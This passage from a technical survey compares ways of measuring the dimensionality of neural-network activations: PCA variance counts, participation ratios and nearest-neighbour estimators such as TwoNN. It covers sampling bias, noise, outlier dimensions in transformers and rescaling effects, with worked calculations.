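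An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the long tail is not just noise, which is a reason to avoid a low threshold. They removed principal directions from models' representations and tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Pythia-6.9B normally scored 89.6%. Without its top 50 directions it scored 90.6%, and with only those 50 it scored 32.7%. The components beyond the first 50 clearly contain useful information. The experiment does not show that the thousands of components between the 90% and 99% thresholds matter, because removing the top 50 also leaves all the middle-ranked components in place.

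### Too few inputs, and noise

With N inputs, at most N − 1 eigenvalues are nonzero. The m largest hold at least a fraction m/(N − 1) of the variance, so the 90% count is at most 0.9(N − 1), rounded up. For the 500-image clouds in the middle layers of the image classifiers, this lowers the maximum 90% count from 499 to 450.

More inputs than units are still not enough for an accurate spectrum. The Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which Hadfield reviews, describes the eigenvalues of purely random data. If the true variance is 1 in all D directions, the observed eigenvalues spread over the range

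$$\left(1 - \sqrt{D/N}\right)^2 \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \left(1 + \sqrt{D/N}\right)^2 .$$

If the activations of 4,096 units have a true variance of 1 in every direction, the variances PCA estimates from 10,000 inputs still fall smoothly from 2.69 to 0.13, a ratio of about 21. Sampling inflates the large eigenvalues and shrinks the small ones, so it makes PCA counts too low.

Having too few inputs lowers the PCA count most when the variance threshold is high. With only 500 inputs from the 1/k cloud, the participation ratio would drop from 48 to about 44, while the 99% count would drop from 3,748 to at most 495.

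Noise has the opposite effect. Independent noise with variance σ² in every unit adds σ² to every eigenvalue, and in a wide layer these small increases add up to a large total. Suppose a cloud has a variance of 1 in ten directions and none in the other 4,086, so its 90% count is 9. Noise with a variance of 0.001 per unit adds 4.1 to the total variance of 10 and raises the 90% count to 2,687. The participation ratio rises from 10 to about 20.

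*Residual-Stream Burden* gives a real example from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. These models can learn to predict a mixture of clean data and noise, and in the case the paper analyses, the noise adds exactly 1 to every eigenvalue. This raises the 90% count from 8 to 668 for patches of raw pixels, but only from 563 to 651 for the DINOv2 features, which already have a broad spectrum.

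Noise of this kind is a bigger problem for brain recordings than for artificial networks, where the same input normally produces the same activations. Artificial networks still have rounding errors, which matter for the smallest eigenvalues. To measure those eigenvalues in the residual stream, *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) computed the covariance in double precision and used at least ten samples per dimension. Lee and colleagues used 10,000 prompts, which is about two per dimension in the widest Pythia model. A 99% count doesn't require such accurate values for the smallest eigenvalues, but with so few samples it is probably somewhat too low for that model.

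### Correcting the participation ratio

Chun and colleagues traced the small-sample bias of the participation ratio to products in which the same input appears twice. The argument is easiest to follow when the activations have a known mean of zero. Let $x_i$ be the activations for input i. The sum of squared eigenvalues, the denominator of the participation ratio, is then an average over all pairs of inputs:

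$$\sum_k \lambda_k^2 = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} (x_i \cdot x_j)^2 .$$

When i and j are different inputs, the expected value of $(x_i \cdot x_j)^2$ is the true sum of squared eigenvalues. When i = j, the term is $\|x_i\|^4$. If all the points are about equally far from the origin, this is close to the square of the total variance, which is larger than the true sum by a factor equal to the participation ratio. One term in N has i = j, and together these terms add about 1/N to the inverse of the participation ratio, which is the bias in the formula given earlier.

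The correction leaves these terms out and averages over the remaining pairs:

$$\widehat{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} (x_i \cdot x_j)^2 .$$

The numerator is corrected the same way, by averaging $\|x_i\|^2 \|x_j\|^2$ over pairs of different inputs. When the mean is estimated from the data, there are further terms involving three or four inputs, and the inputs in each term must also all be different. If the recorded units are a sample from a larger population, the method also leaves out products that repeat a unit. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

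Chun and colleagues first tried the estimator on artificial data with a true dimension of 50. With 200 inputs and 100 units, their formula predicts an uncorrected estimate of about 29, even without noise. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. On recordings from the visual systems of mice, macaques and humans, where the true dimension is unknown, the corrected estimate changed less with sample size than the alternatives.

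They then applied it to a Llama 3 model with 4,096 units per layer, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low, because 48 points cannot give a value above 47. It still showed the same overall profile across layers, rising towards the middle of the network and then falling. Correcting for the inputs alone worked as well as the full correction, because every unit in the layer was available.

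The correction is negligible for large samples. With the 10,000 prompts that Lee and colleagues used, it would raise a participation ratio of 30 to only 30.1, so a shortage of inputs does not explain why their participation ratios were below the TwoNN estimates. The correction does not apply to PCA counts, because it works for sums of powers of the eigenvalues, which can be written as averages over different inputs, and a threshold count is not such a sum.

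### Flat and curved clouds with the same kind of spectrum

Flat data can have a spectrum without a gap, so Ansuini and colleagues inferred too much when they took the absence of a gap, by itself, as an indication that the data do not lie on a flat surface. For example, a Gaussian cloud with variance 1/k along the kth of 4,096 perpendicular axes has no gap in its spectrum, yet it is flat. It fills the whole space, so its intrinsic and linear dimensions are both 4,096, although nearest-neighbour estimates from any practical number of points would be far lower.

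A curved surface can also have a spectrum that decays slowly. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) fed points from a two-dimensional square into a network with random weights. The spectrum of the activations decayed smoothly over hundreds of components, and the first two held only 14% and 12% of the variance. After training, the first two together held 99.57%. Two coordinates specify every input, so the intrinsic dimension of the activations is at most 2 both before and after training. The random network spread the variance over hundreds of components by bending the square, and smooth surfaces in general can produce power-law spectra.

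A slowly decaying spectrum therefore explains why PCA needs hundreds or thousands of components to reach 90% or 99% of the variance, whether the cloud is flat or curved. A low nearest-neighbour estimate is wrong for the Gaussian cloud, where those components are real degrees of freedom, but correct for the random network, where there are only two degrees of freedom.

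## Outlier dimensions with very large variance

In many transformers, a few coordinates of a layer's activations are far larger than the rest, or vary far more between inputs. These outlier dimensions make the activation cloud anisotropic, meaning it extends much further in some directions than in others. They add a few very large eigenvalues at the top of the spectrum, rather than the thousands of small ones found in a slowly decaying spectrum. They can lower the participation ratio to single figures, but they can't produce a high PCA count.

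### Discovery in language models

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found outlier dimensions in BERT, an early transformer language model, and in several related models. Each BERT layer ends with LayerNorm, which gives every token's activations the same mean and variance, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. In the standard version of BERT, 2 of the 768 coordinates had extreme factors and constants in at least half of the layers. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, also had two such coordinates. Setting the factors and constants of RoBERTa's two coordinates to zero in every layer, 48 numbers in all, raised its loss on Wikipedia text from 1.99 to 7.85. Doing the same to randomly chosen coordinates raised the loss only to 2.00.

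*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen tokens. This average is 1 if all the activations point in the same direction and near 0 if they are spread evenly over all directions. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet it was 0.98, and one coordinate contributed 99.6% of that value. Without the five dominant coordinates, the average was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four models tested.

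Unlike Kovaleva and colleagues, they found that zeroing the dominant coordinates in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the model's predictions. The results are compatible because Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the coordinates in every layer, so the damage could build up.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that in BERT and RoBERTa, the size of a token's activation in an outlier dimension correlates with how often the token appears in the training text. They also found two outlier dimensions in a vision transformer, so language is not the only source. Disabling both dimensions cut the vision transformer's accuracy on a 100-category image test from 92.5% to 84.9%.

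*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) defines an outlier dimension as a coordinate with at least five times the average variance. In a layer of 768 units, a coordinate can meet this threshold with only 0.65% of the total variance, which is too little to change any of the linear measures much. The largest variance was about 3,512 in GPT-2 but only 4.87 in BERT, so outliers differ greatly in strength. They can also carry information about a task. After training GPT-2 on classification tasks, Rudman and colleagues could classify sentences from its highest-variance coordinate alone, with an average loss in performance of about 3%.

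### A large mean and a large variance

A coordinate can stand out because its average is far from zero or because it varies a lot. Only the variation affects the gap between the PCA and nearest-neighbour estimates, because PCA subtracts the average and a constant offset cancels in the distances that nearest-neighbour methods use.

Some analyses do not subtract the mean. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), for example, computes a participation ratio from each coordinate's summed squared activations, and notes that the ratio falls to 1 if one coordinate accounts for the entire total. In the last layer of XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel found one coordinate with a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of that mean is about 98.6% of the total mean squared activation across all 768 coordinates, so an uncentred participation ratio would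 be about 1.03 even if the coordinate never varied. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) centres its data to avoid this problem, and reports smaller values without centring.

The choice of tokens can turn a constant into a variance. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical activation, at a single token position and nearly the same for every input. If every point in the cloud comes from that position, the large value is a constant and centring removes it. But some researchers pool all the tokens of each prompt. Suppose that a prompt has 100 tokens and that one coordinate equals 1,000 at one of them and 0 at the rest. Its variance is

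$$0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1000^2 = 9900 .$$

If 4,096 other coordinates are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, this coordinate holds 71% of the total variance, and the participation ratio is about 2 instead of the 4,096 it would be without this coordinate. The TwoNN estimate would hardly change, because 99% of the points have the same value in this coordinate, and the nearest neighbours of almost all of those points share that value.

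### Effect on the participation ratio and the PCA count

Suppose that one direction holds a share f of the variance and that the remaining directions have a participation ratio of P on their own. The participation ratio of the whole cloud is

$$PR = \frac{1}{f^2 + (1-f)^2/P} .$$

With f = 0.5 and P = 500, this is 1/(0.25 + 0.0005), or just under 4. The outlier direction cuts the participation ratio by a factor of 125.

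The PCA count changes much less. To reach 90% of the total variance, the outlier supplies 50% and the other directions must supply 40%, which is 80% of the variance they hold. In general, for a threshold s above f, the other directions must supply a fraction

$$\frac{s-f}{1-f}$$

of their own variance. This is always less than s, so an outlier lowers the threshold that the rest of the spectrum has to meet. It can raise the count by at most one, since the outlier is itself a component.

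The table adds one outlier direction to the cloud of 4,096 directions with variances proportional to 1/k from the previous section.

| Outlier's share of total variance | Participation ratio | 90% PCA count | 99% PCA count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 1,683 | 3,748 |
| 9% | 40 | 1,542 | 3,716 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 693 | 3,430 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 49 | 2,627 |

A strong outlier can make the 90% count very low, and the count is 1 if the outlier has more than 90% of the variance. The 99% count is still 70% of its original value when an outlier has 80% of the variance.

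### Outliers in recent models

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured the variance of individual coordinates in eight Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the last layer, the highest-variance coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together held about 19% (4% to 31%). If one coordinate holds 9% of the variance, the participation ratio can be at most 123, and if it holds 17%, at most 35.

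They then capped the values of the top five coordinates at three standard deviations from the mean and recomputed the participation ratio. The ratio hardly changed, and the models stayed in the same order. The test rules out a few extreme values as the cause of the low participation ratios, but it does not remove the outlier dimensions. Capping a normally distributed coordinate at three standard deviations lowers its variance by only about 0.5%, so a coordinate with 9% of the total variance would still have about 9%.

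Outliers are probably much stronger in the middle layers, where Chakraborty and colleagues found that, in all eight models, nearly all the variance lay in a single direction. They pooled the tokens of each prompt, so massive activations at one position could produce this result in the way calculated above.

Measurements in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also support a link between extreme activations and low PCA counts. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached around 8,000. Models with such large values in their middle layers needed only one or two components to explain 50–90% of the variance in those layers. Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model, with activations of at most 30–40, needed hundreds. The Llama-3-8B result conflicts with Chakraborty and colleagues' finding of a single dominant direction in the same model, perhaps because the two papers used different tokens.

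*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports an outlier in a closely related model, Llama-3.1, that appears at some tokens but not others. Coordinate 788 alone holds 32% of the residual stream's variance at tokens within the text, so the participation ratio there can be at most 9.8. The outlier is absent at the control token used to read the model's decisions.

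### Effect on nearest-neighbour estimates

An outlier dimension can dominate the distances between typical pairs of points. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the distances between random pairs of tokens before and after removing the three coordinates with the most variance. In layer 9 of GPT-2, the distances in the remaining 765 coordinates explained only 0.2% of the variation in the full distances. The figure was 97% in layer 11, and more than 75% in all but one layer of BERT.

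Nearest neighbours, unlike typical pairs, tend to have similar values in the outlier dimension. If enough points have similar values there, the other coordinates still determine which of them is closest. For example, if 10,000 points have nearest neighbours about 1 unit away, and an added coordinate spreads them evenly over a range of 100, each point still has about 200 others within 1 unit of it along that coordinate. With a range of 100,000, however, consecutive points along it are 10 units apart on average. If the original cloud is only a few units wide, it now resembles a line, and TwoNN gives a value near 1.

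Ansuini and colleagues demonstrated the effect on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They gave each image i its own random number $\xi_i$ between 0 and 1 and added the same amount to all its pixels:

$$x_i^\star = x_i + \lambda \xi_i (1, 1, \dots, 1), \qquad \lambda = 100 .$$

Varying image brightness stretches the data cloud along one direction, from dark to bright. The TwoNN estimate for the input images fell from about 13 to about 3.

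The added brightness raises the exact intrinsic dimension by 1, because locating an image takes one more coordinate, or leaves it unchanged if overall brightness already varied freely. The estimate still fell because stretching the cloud left each image with fewer others of similar brightness, so brightness accounted for more of the distance between nearest neighbours.

A network trained on the altered images still reached about 98% accuracy, and its TwoNN estimate rose in the first layers and then fell. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that the early layers of image classifiers remove such irrelevant variation, which would explain why estimates often rise there. If so, part of the change in TwoNN across layers comes from changes in the relative scale of directions rather than in intrinsic dimension.

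A strong enough outlier therefore lowers both kinds of estimate, but a moderate concentration of variance can lower the participation ratio alone. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) found that in a speech-recognition model, the participation ratio for clean audio fell from 57 at layer 15 to 37 at layer 17, the final layer, while the TwoNN estimate rose from 9.0 to 12.3. The paper attributes the fall to variance concentrating in fewer directions.

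### Rescaling and standardising the coordinates

The function a network computes does not determine the scale of its hidden units. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. If we multiply its activations by a positive number s and divide its outgoing weights by s, the network still gives the same output for every input. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that this rescaling multiplies the unit's variance by s².

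This makes it possible to create an outlier dimension by hand. For example, 4,096 uncorrelated units with variance 1 have a participation ratio of 4,096 and a 90% PCA count of 3,687. Multiplying one unit by 64 leaves the network's function unchanged, but that unit then holds half the variance, the participation ratio falls to 4, and the 90% count falls to 3,277.

Nearest-neighbour estimates can change too. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) applied an invertible linear transformation to a network's hidden activations and compensated for it in the final classifier. The predictions stayed the same, but about 28% of nearest neighbours changed. With enough points, TwoNN would still approach the same value before and after the transformation, because an invertible linear map does not change the intrinsic dimension.

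Standardising, which Ansuini and colleagues applied before PCA, gives every coordinate a variance of 1. At the control token in Llama-3.1, standardising raised the participation ratio from 10.2 to 14.2. It also gives every coordinate the same average weight in squared distances, so a point's nearest neighbours may change and the TwoNN estimate can rise or fall.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising because it made cosine similarities agree better with human judgements of word similarity in nearly all layers. It has two drawbacks for measuring dimension:

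- It amplifies coordinates that barely vary. If all but ten of 4,096 uncorrelated units carry only faint noise, standardising gives the noise the same weight as the other ten and raises the 90% PCA count to 3,687.
- It removes an outlier only if the outlier lies along a coordinate axis. The brightness shift on MNIST would survive, because it moves all the pixels together. Similarly, if every pair of 4,096 coordinates has a correlation of 0.5, one direction still holds half the variance after standardising.

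The second drawback also makes standardised measures depend on the choice of axes. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, rotated the residual streams of five small language models and adjusted the weights to keep the outputs the same. A rotation preserves the spectrum and all distances, so ordinary PCA counts, participation ratios and TwoNN estimates do not change. Standardised versions of these measures can change, because the rotation mixes coordinates with different variances.

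Karasan's main target was parallel analysis, a method that keeps the components whose variance exceeds the level expected from uncorrelated coordinates. It estimates this level by shuffling each coordinate separately across the points, which preserves the coordinate's variance but breaks its correlations. An outlier dimension therefore raises both the expected level and the observed variance, so it may not count as a component. It does count once a rotation spreads its variance over many coordinates. When the data were centred but not standardised, rotation changed the number of components in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, although the spectrum stayed the same. The changes were mostly small. In the full procedure, which included standardising, the median change was 2 components, from a typical count of 39.

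The table summarises which measures each operation can change.

| Measure | Adding a constant | Rotating | Rescaling coordinates separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact intrinsic and linear dimension | No | No | No |
| Participation ratio and PCA count | No | No | Yes |
| TwoNN estimate | No | No | Yes |
| Any of these estimates after standardising | No | Yes | No |

### How much of the gap outliers explain

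Outlier dimensions can explain why the participation ratio is sometimes below the TwoNN estimate, as in the Pythia models. A direction with 22% of the variance keeps the participation ratio at about 20 or less, however the remaining variance is spread across the thousands of other directions. A steep power-law spectrum can have the same effect without any outlying coordinate.

Outlier dimensions explain little of the gap between TwoNN estimates in the tens and PCA counts in the thousands. To widen that gap, an outlier would have to lower the TwoNN estimate by a larger factor than it lowers the PCA count. This is possible, but a fourfold drop like the one on MNIST would still leave a factor of 25 unexplained in a hundredfold gap.

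The gap is also large where outliers are weak or rare. Standardising the coordinates barely changed Ansuini and colleagues' PCA results, so outlying coordinates did not cause their high counts. Rudman and colleagues found far fewer outlier dimensions in Pythia models than in BERT and its relatives (4 in the smallest Pythia model they tested, against 62 in BERT). The two estimates still differ a hundredfold in the Pythia models.

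## Underestimation by nearest-neighbour methods

The gap also widens when the nearest-neighbour estimate is too low. This happens in a flat cloud with hundreds of dimensions, for any practical number of points, because even the closest neighbours are far apart. The gap can then be 30 or more, even without outliers, curvature or clusters.

### Neighbours that are too far away

TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE all assume that the probability within a distance r of a point grows as $r^d$, which is true only when r is small. A round Gaussian cloud, with the same variance in all D directions, shows what happens at larger distances. Let $\bar r$ be the root-mean-square distance between two points. The number of pairs at distance r, counted in equal steps of log r, is proportional to

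$$r^{D} \exp\left(-\frac{D\, r^2}{2 \bar r^2}\right),$$

and the slope of its logarithm against log r is

$$D\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{\bar r^2}\right).$$

Near r = 0 the slope is D, the correct dimension. It falls to 0.75D at half the typical distance and to about 0.1D at 95% of it. A nearest-neighbour estimator returns roughly the slope at the distance of the nearest neighbours, so it underestimates D more when they are farther away.

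In high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are almost as far away as a typical point. The squared distance between two points is a sum of D independent terms, one for each dimension, and the relative spread of such a sum shrinks as D grows. In 4,096 dimensions, the distances between random pairs typically vary by about 1%. The closest of 10,000 points is only 4–5% nearer than a typical one, so the slope of log neighbour count against log distance at that range is 8–9% of D.

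Collecting more data barely helps. A round Gaussian cloud needs about 3,600 points in 20 dimensions, about 10¹⁵ in 100, and more than 10⁵⁶⁰ in 4,096 before the typical distance to a nearest neighbour falls to half the typical distance between two points.

The underestimation depends on the dimension of the point cloud, not the dimension of the space around it. Schulte and Rügamer kept the true dimension at 50 and varied the ambient dimension. The TwoNN and MLE estimates were always too low, but they hardly changed with the ambient dimension, because placing a cloud in a higher-dimensional space doesn't change the distances between its points.

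### Tests on data of known dimension

To measure the bias, Schulte and Rügamer sampled 5,000 points evenly from solid balls of known dimension, with 20 samples for each dimension. TwoNN and MLE both underestimated the dimension, and the shortfall grew steeply with the true dimension. Changing the number of neighbours in MLE did not remove the bias. For a ball of 1,000 dimensions, a calculation like the one above gives a TwoNN estimate of roughly 200.

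The bias is small at low dimensions. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) tested several estimators on 2,500 points from spheres. On a 6-dimensional sphere, TwoNN gave 5.85, GRIDE 5.86 and MLE 5.89. On a 10-dimensional sphere, TwoNN and GRIDE both gave 9.40 and MLE gave 9.26. The shortfall kept growing up to 40 dimensions, the highest tested.

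They also used a standard collection of 24 artificial data sets, some flat and some curved, with dimensions from 1 to 70. With 5,000 points, the average error was about 10% for TwoNN and GRIDE and 12% for MLE. With 625 points, it was about 14% for TwoNN and GRIDE and 22% for MLE.

Most of these tests use simple shapes. Das, Iosue and Albert (2026), in *HomID*, built a harder benchmark from curved spaces in which every point has the same surroundings but the surface bends differently in different directions. One example is the set of all planes of a given dimension through the origin of a larger space. The uniformity rules out uneven density as a cause of error. Averaged over five families of such spaces, the errors were:

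| Estimator | Average error |
|---|---|
| TwoNN | 11.5% |
| PCA applied to small neighbourhoods | 12.1% |
| MLE | 19.1% |
| ABID (angles between neighbours) | 20.8% |
| CorrInt (growth in the number of close pairs) | 75.4% |
| DANCo (distances and angles) | 121.5% |

The figure for DANCo comes mostly from one family, on which its error was 547%. Most estimators did worse on these spaces than on spheres of the same dimension. The errors are absolute values, so they cannot be used to tell whether an estimate was too high or too low.

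An 11.5% error is negligible compared with a hundredfold gap. But these benchmarks provide little evidence about activations whose true dimension might be in the hundreds or thousands, and few have variances as uneven as a trained network's.

### An estimator that corrects for sample size

Ong and colleagues designed their own estimator, L2N2, to reduce the bias. It uses the same two distances as TwoNN, but takes the logarithm of their ratio twice:

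$$\bar L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \log \frac{r_{2,i}}{r_{1,i}} .$$

As N grows, $\bar L$ provably approaches log d + 0.577 (Euler's constant) for points on any smooth surface, if their density on the surface is bounded and stays above zero. MLE also converges to the true dimension under similar conditions, so this guarantee alone does not imply that L2N2 is more accurate with few points.

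The correction comes from calibration. For each sample size, Ong and colleagues generated round Gaussian clouds of known dimension and fitted the line

$$\bar L = \alpha \log d + \beta .$$

The method estimates the dimension of new data by computing $\bar L$ and solving this equation for d. With 10,000 points and dimensions of 10 to 40, the fit gave α = 0.782 and β = 1.088, far from the limiting values of 1 and 0.577. Increasing the number of points to 500,000 raised α only to 0.851.

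On the 10-dimensional sphere, L2N2 gave 10.05. Its average error on the 24 data sets with 5,000 points was 9.3%, slightly better than TwoNN's 10.2%. It also gave higher values than TwoNN on photographs and handwritten digits, whose true dimension is unknown. As an indirect check, Ong and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. On the digits, the reconstruction error averaged 0.0143 when the number of values matched TwoNN's estimate of the dimension and 0.0119 when it matched L2N2's. Using more values than that did not reduce the error.

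The calibration also indicates how much bias to expect in a typical estimate for a neural network. Without correction, a value of 20 from 10,000 points corresponds to

$$\log d = \frac{\log 20 + 0.577 - 1.088}{0.782},$$

or a dimension of about 24. So if activations formed a round cloud, a TwoNN estimate of 20 would be only slightly too low, and the bias would explain almost none of the gap. The bias can matter much more when the variances are uneven.

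### TwoNN on flat Gaussian clouds

We can approximate the TwoNN estimate for a Gaussian cloud with any spectrum. Half the squared distance between two random points is the sum $S = \sum_k \lambda_k Z_k^2$ given earlier, with standard normal $Z_k$. With N points, the nearest neighbour lies at about the distance r where the probability that two random points are closer than r is 1/N. The TwoNN estimate is roughly the slope of the log of this probability against log r at that distance.

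1. For any θ > 0, the probability that S is below s satisfies
$$\log P(S \le s) \;\le\; \theta s - \tfrac12 \sum_k \log(1 + 2\theta\lambda_k).$$
2. The bound is tightest when $s = \sum_k \lambda_k/(1+2\theta\lambda_k)$. Large-deviation theory, which deals with rare events, uses this tightest bound as an approximation to log P itself.
3. With this choice of θ, log P changes with s at the rate θ. Because s is proportional to the squared distance, the slope against log distance is 2θs.
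4. Writing c for 1/(2θ) gives
$$\hat d \;\approx\; \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + c}.$$

Setting the probability to 1/N determines c:

$$\frac12 \sum_k \left[ \log\left(1 + \frac{\lambda_k}{c}\right) - \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + c} \right] = \log N .$$

A direction with a variance far above c adds almost 1 to the estimate, while one with a variance far below c adds almost nothing. Adding points lowers c, but slowly, because N enters the equation only as a logarithm.

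The approximation leaves out a factor in the probability and treats all points alike, although points near the centre of the cloud have closer neighbours. The fits by Ong and colleagues provide a check. A mean of $\bar L$ corresponds to an uncorrected dimension of $\exp(\bar L - 0.577)$, which for a round 40-dimensional cloud gives:

| Number of points | From the fits | From the sum |
|---|---|---|
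| 100 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| 1,000 | 26.8 | 24.7 |
| 10,000 | 29.8 | 27.2 |
| 500,000 | 33.4 | 30.3 |

The sum is 7–9% lower than the fits. Its values for thousands of dimensions, far outside this range, are less accurate but should still have the right order of magnitude.

For 10,000 points in a round cloud of 4,096 dimensions, c is about ten times the variance of each direction. Each direction therefore adds about 0.09 to the estimate, for a total of about 380. With a million points, the estimate would be about 460.

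With variances proportional to 1/k, the estimate falls to about 110. If the largest variance is 1, c is 0.049 here, so only the first 20 directions add more than half a dimension each. The table compares this cloud with others that have power-law spectra, using the PCA results calculated earlier.

| Exponent α | Participation ratio | 99% PCA count | TwoNN (approximate) | 99% count / TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
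| 0 (round cloud) | 4,096 | 4,056 | 380 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 212 | 3,929 | 170 | 23 |
| 1.0 | 48 | 3,748 | 110 | 35 |
| 1.2 | 16 | 3,225 | 70 | 47 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 1,229 | 40 | 31 |

All these clouds are flat and have an intrinsic dimension of exactly 4,096. For exponents of 1 to 1.5, the gap based on the 99% count is 30 or more, while the participation ratio is below the TwoNN estimate. The Pythia models showed the same order on the artificial grammar, but since flat clouds also produce it, this order is not evidence of curvature.

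The TwoNN estimates in the table are still higher than the values of 10 to 20 found in many networks. A steeper power law does not solve this. An exponent of 2 lowers the TwoNN estimate to about 22, but it also lowers the 99% PCA count to 60, so the gap between the two almost disappears.

A flat cloud can combine a low TwoNN estimate with a high PCA count if its spectrum has two distinct parts. Suppose ten directions have a variance of 1 each and the other 4,086 share a total variance of 0.5. Ten components cover 90% of the variance, but covering 99% takes 3,238. The approximation gives a TwoNN estimate of about 17, of which the ten strong directions contribute 9.4 and the thousands of faint ones 7.5. The 99% PCA count is therefore about 190 times the TwoNN estimate. Measurements are needed to determine whether real activations have a spectrum that could produce such a gap, and a Gaussian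 surrogate with the same covariance can help.

The approximation also casts doubt on high estimates from small samples. Ansuini and colleagues obtained TwoNN estimates of 100 to 120 from 500 images in the middle layers of image classifiers. A round Gaussian cloud would need about 470 dimensions to give an estimate of 100 from 500 points. That is close to the largest PCA count such a sample allows, so there might be little or no real gap between the PCA and nearest-neighbour dimensions of these layers.

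### A link between TwoNN and the participation ratio

Hadfield derived a different approximation, which suggests that TwoNN should be close to a participation ratio. It starts from the same weighted sum of squared normal variables and uses Patnaik's approximation to replace the sum with a scaled chi-squared variable with the same mean and variance. The chi-squared variable has ν degrees of freedom, where ν is the participation ratio of the sum's weights. Near zero, the probability that a chi-squared variable is below x grows as $x^{\nu/2}$. The probability that a random point is closer than the first neighbour is about 1/N, and for the second neighbour it is about 2/N, so their squared distances differ by a factor of $2^{2/\nu}$ and their distances by $2^{1/\nu}$. Since the median distance ratio in d dimensions is $2^{1/d}$, TwoNN should return about ν.

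Hadfield's notation changes along the way. In the formula for the squared distance, the symbol λ stands for a standard deviation, so the weights are the squares λ², which are the covariance eigenvalues. The next formulas use λ itself as the weight. The final definition, which Hadfield calls the Patnaik–Pearson dimension, uses the singular values of the centred data matrix. These are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues:

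$$PP = \frac{\left(\sum_k \sqrt{\lambda_k}\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k},$$

with $\lambda_k$ again standing for a covariance eigenvalue. The distance argument therefore leads to the ordinary participation ratio, while the definition gives a different quantity. The Patnaik–Pearson dimension is never smaller than the participation ratio, and the two are equal only if all nonzero eigenvalues are equal. For the 4,096-dimensional cloud with variances 1/k, the participation ratio is 48 and the Patnaik–Pearson dimension is about 1,800. Neither is close to the TwoNN estimate of about 110.

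The link does not hold even with the notation corrected, because TwoNN depends on the smallest distances, and matching the mean and variance does not determine those. If D eigenvalues are nonzero, the true probability that a squared distance is below x grows as $x^{D/2}$ near zero, not as $x^{\nu/2}$, however unequal the eigenvalues are. In the table above, TwoNN is far below the participation ratio for the round cloud and far above it for the steepest spectrum.

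For an example with 1,000 points in a plane, Hadfield reports a TwoNN estimate of 1.94 and a Patnaik–Pearson dimension of 1.51. Hadfield suggests regarding the Patnaik–Pearson dimension as global and TwoNN as local, which is better than treating one as a substitute for the other. In Hadfield's measurements on BERT, the Patnaik–Pearson dimension of 512 token embeddings fell from about 380 at the input to about 120 in the last layer. This shows that the variance became less evenly spread, but because TwoNN is local, its estimate need not fall too.

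### Why the exact dimension cannot rise between layers

Schulte and Rügamer argue that comparing nearest-neighbour estimates between layers also fails, though it would work if the bias were the same in every layer. Their reason is that the estimates often increase from one layer to the next, which is impossible for the exact dimension.

Their theorem concerns Lipschitz maps, which stretch the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor L. If a layer is such a map, every input within r/L of a point x ends up within r of the output f(x). The probability near the output therefore satisfies

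$$P_{\text{out}}(r) \;\ge\; P_{\text{in}}(r/L) .$$

Suppose that for small $r$ the input probability scales as $r^{d}$ and the output probability as $r^{d'}$. As $r$ shrinks to zero, the constant factor $L^{-d}$ stops mattering, so the inequality can hold only if $d' \le d$. These exponents are the pointwise dimensions of the input and output, so the pointwise dimension cannot increase from input to output.

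Linear and convolutional layers, ReLU, pooling, normalisation and residual additions are all Lipschitz. Standard self-attention, which a transformer uses to combine tokens, is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded. The theorem does not cover layers whose output can jump, such as those that select the top few of several branches.

Yet Schulte and Rügamer found that estimates do rise in ResNet-34, an image classifier, even when they analysed each category of image separately, so mixing categories does not explain the increases. They also applied GRIDE to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three, although the ambient dimension was 4,096 throughout. The distances to the nearest and 64th-nearest neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratio closer to 1 and so raised the estimate.

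A second result is that every layer of a language model has an exact intrinsic dimension of 0. A model has a finite vocabulary and each prompt has a finite length, so one could in principle number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prompt gives one point, with some positive probability p. Any ball around that point, however small, contains at least probability p. The probability therefore does not shrink to zero with the radius r, so the exponent, and hence the dimension, is 0.

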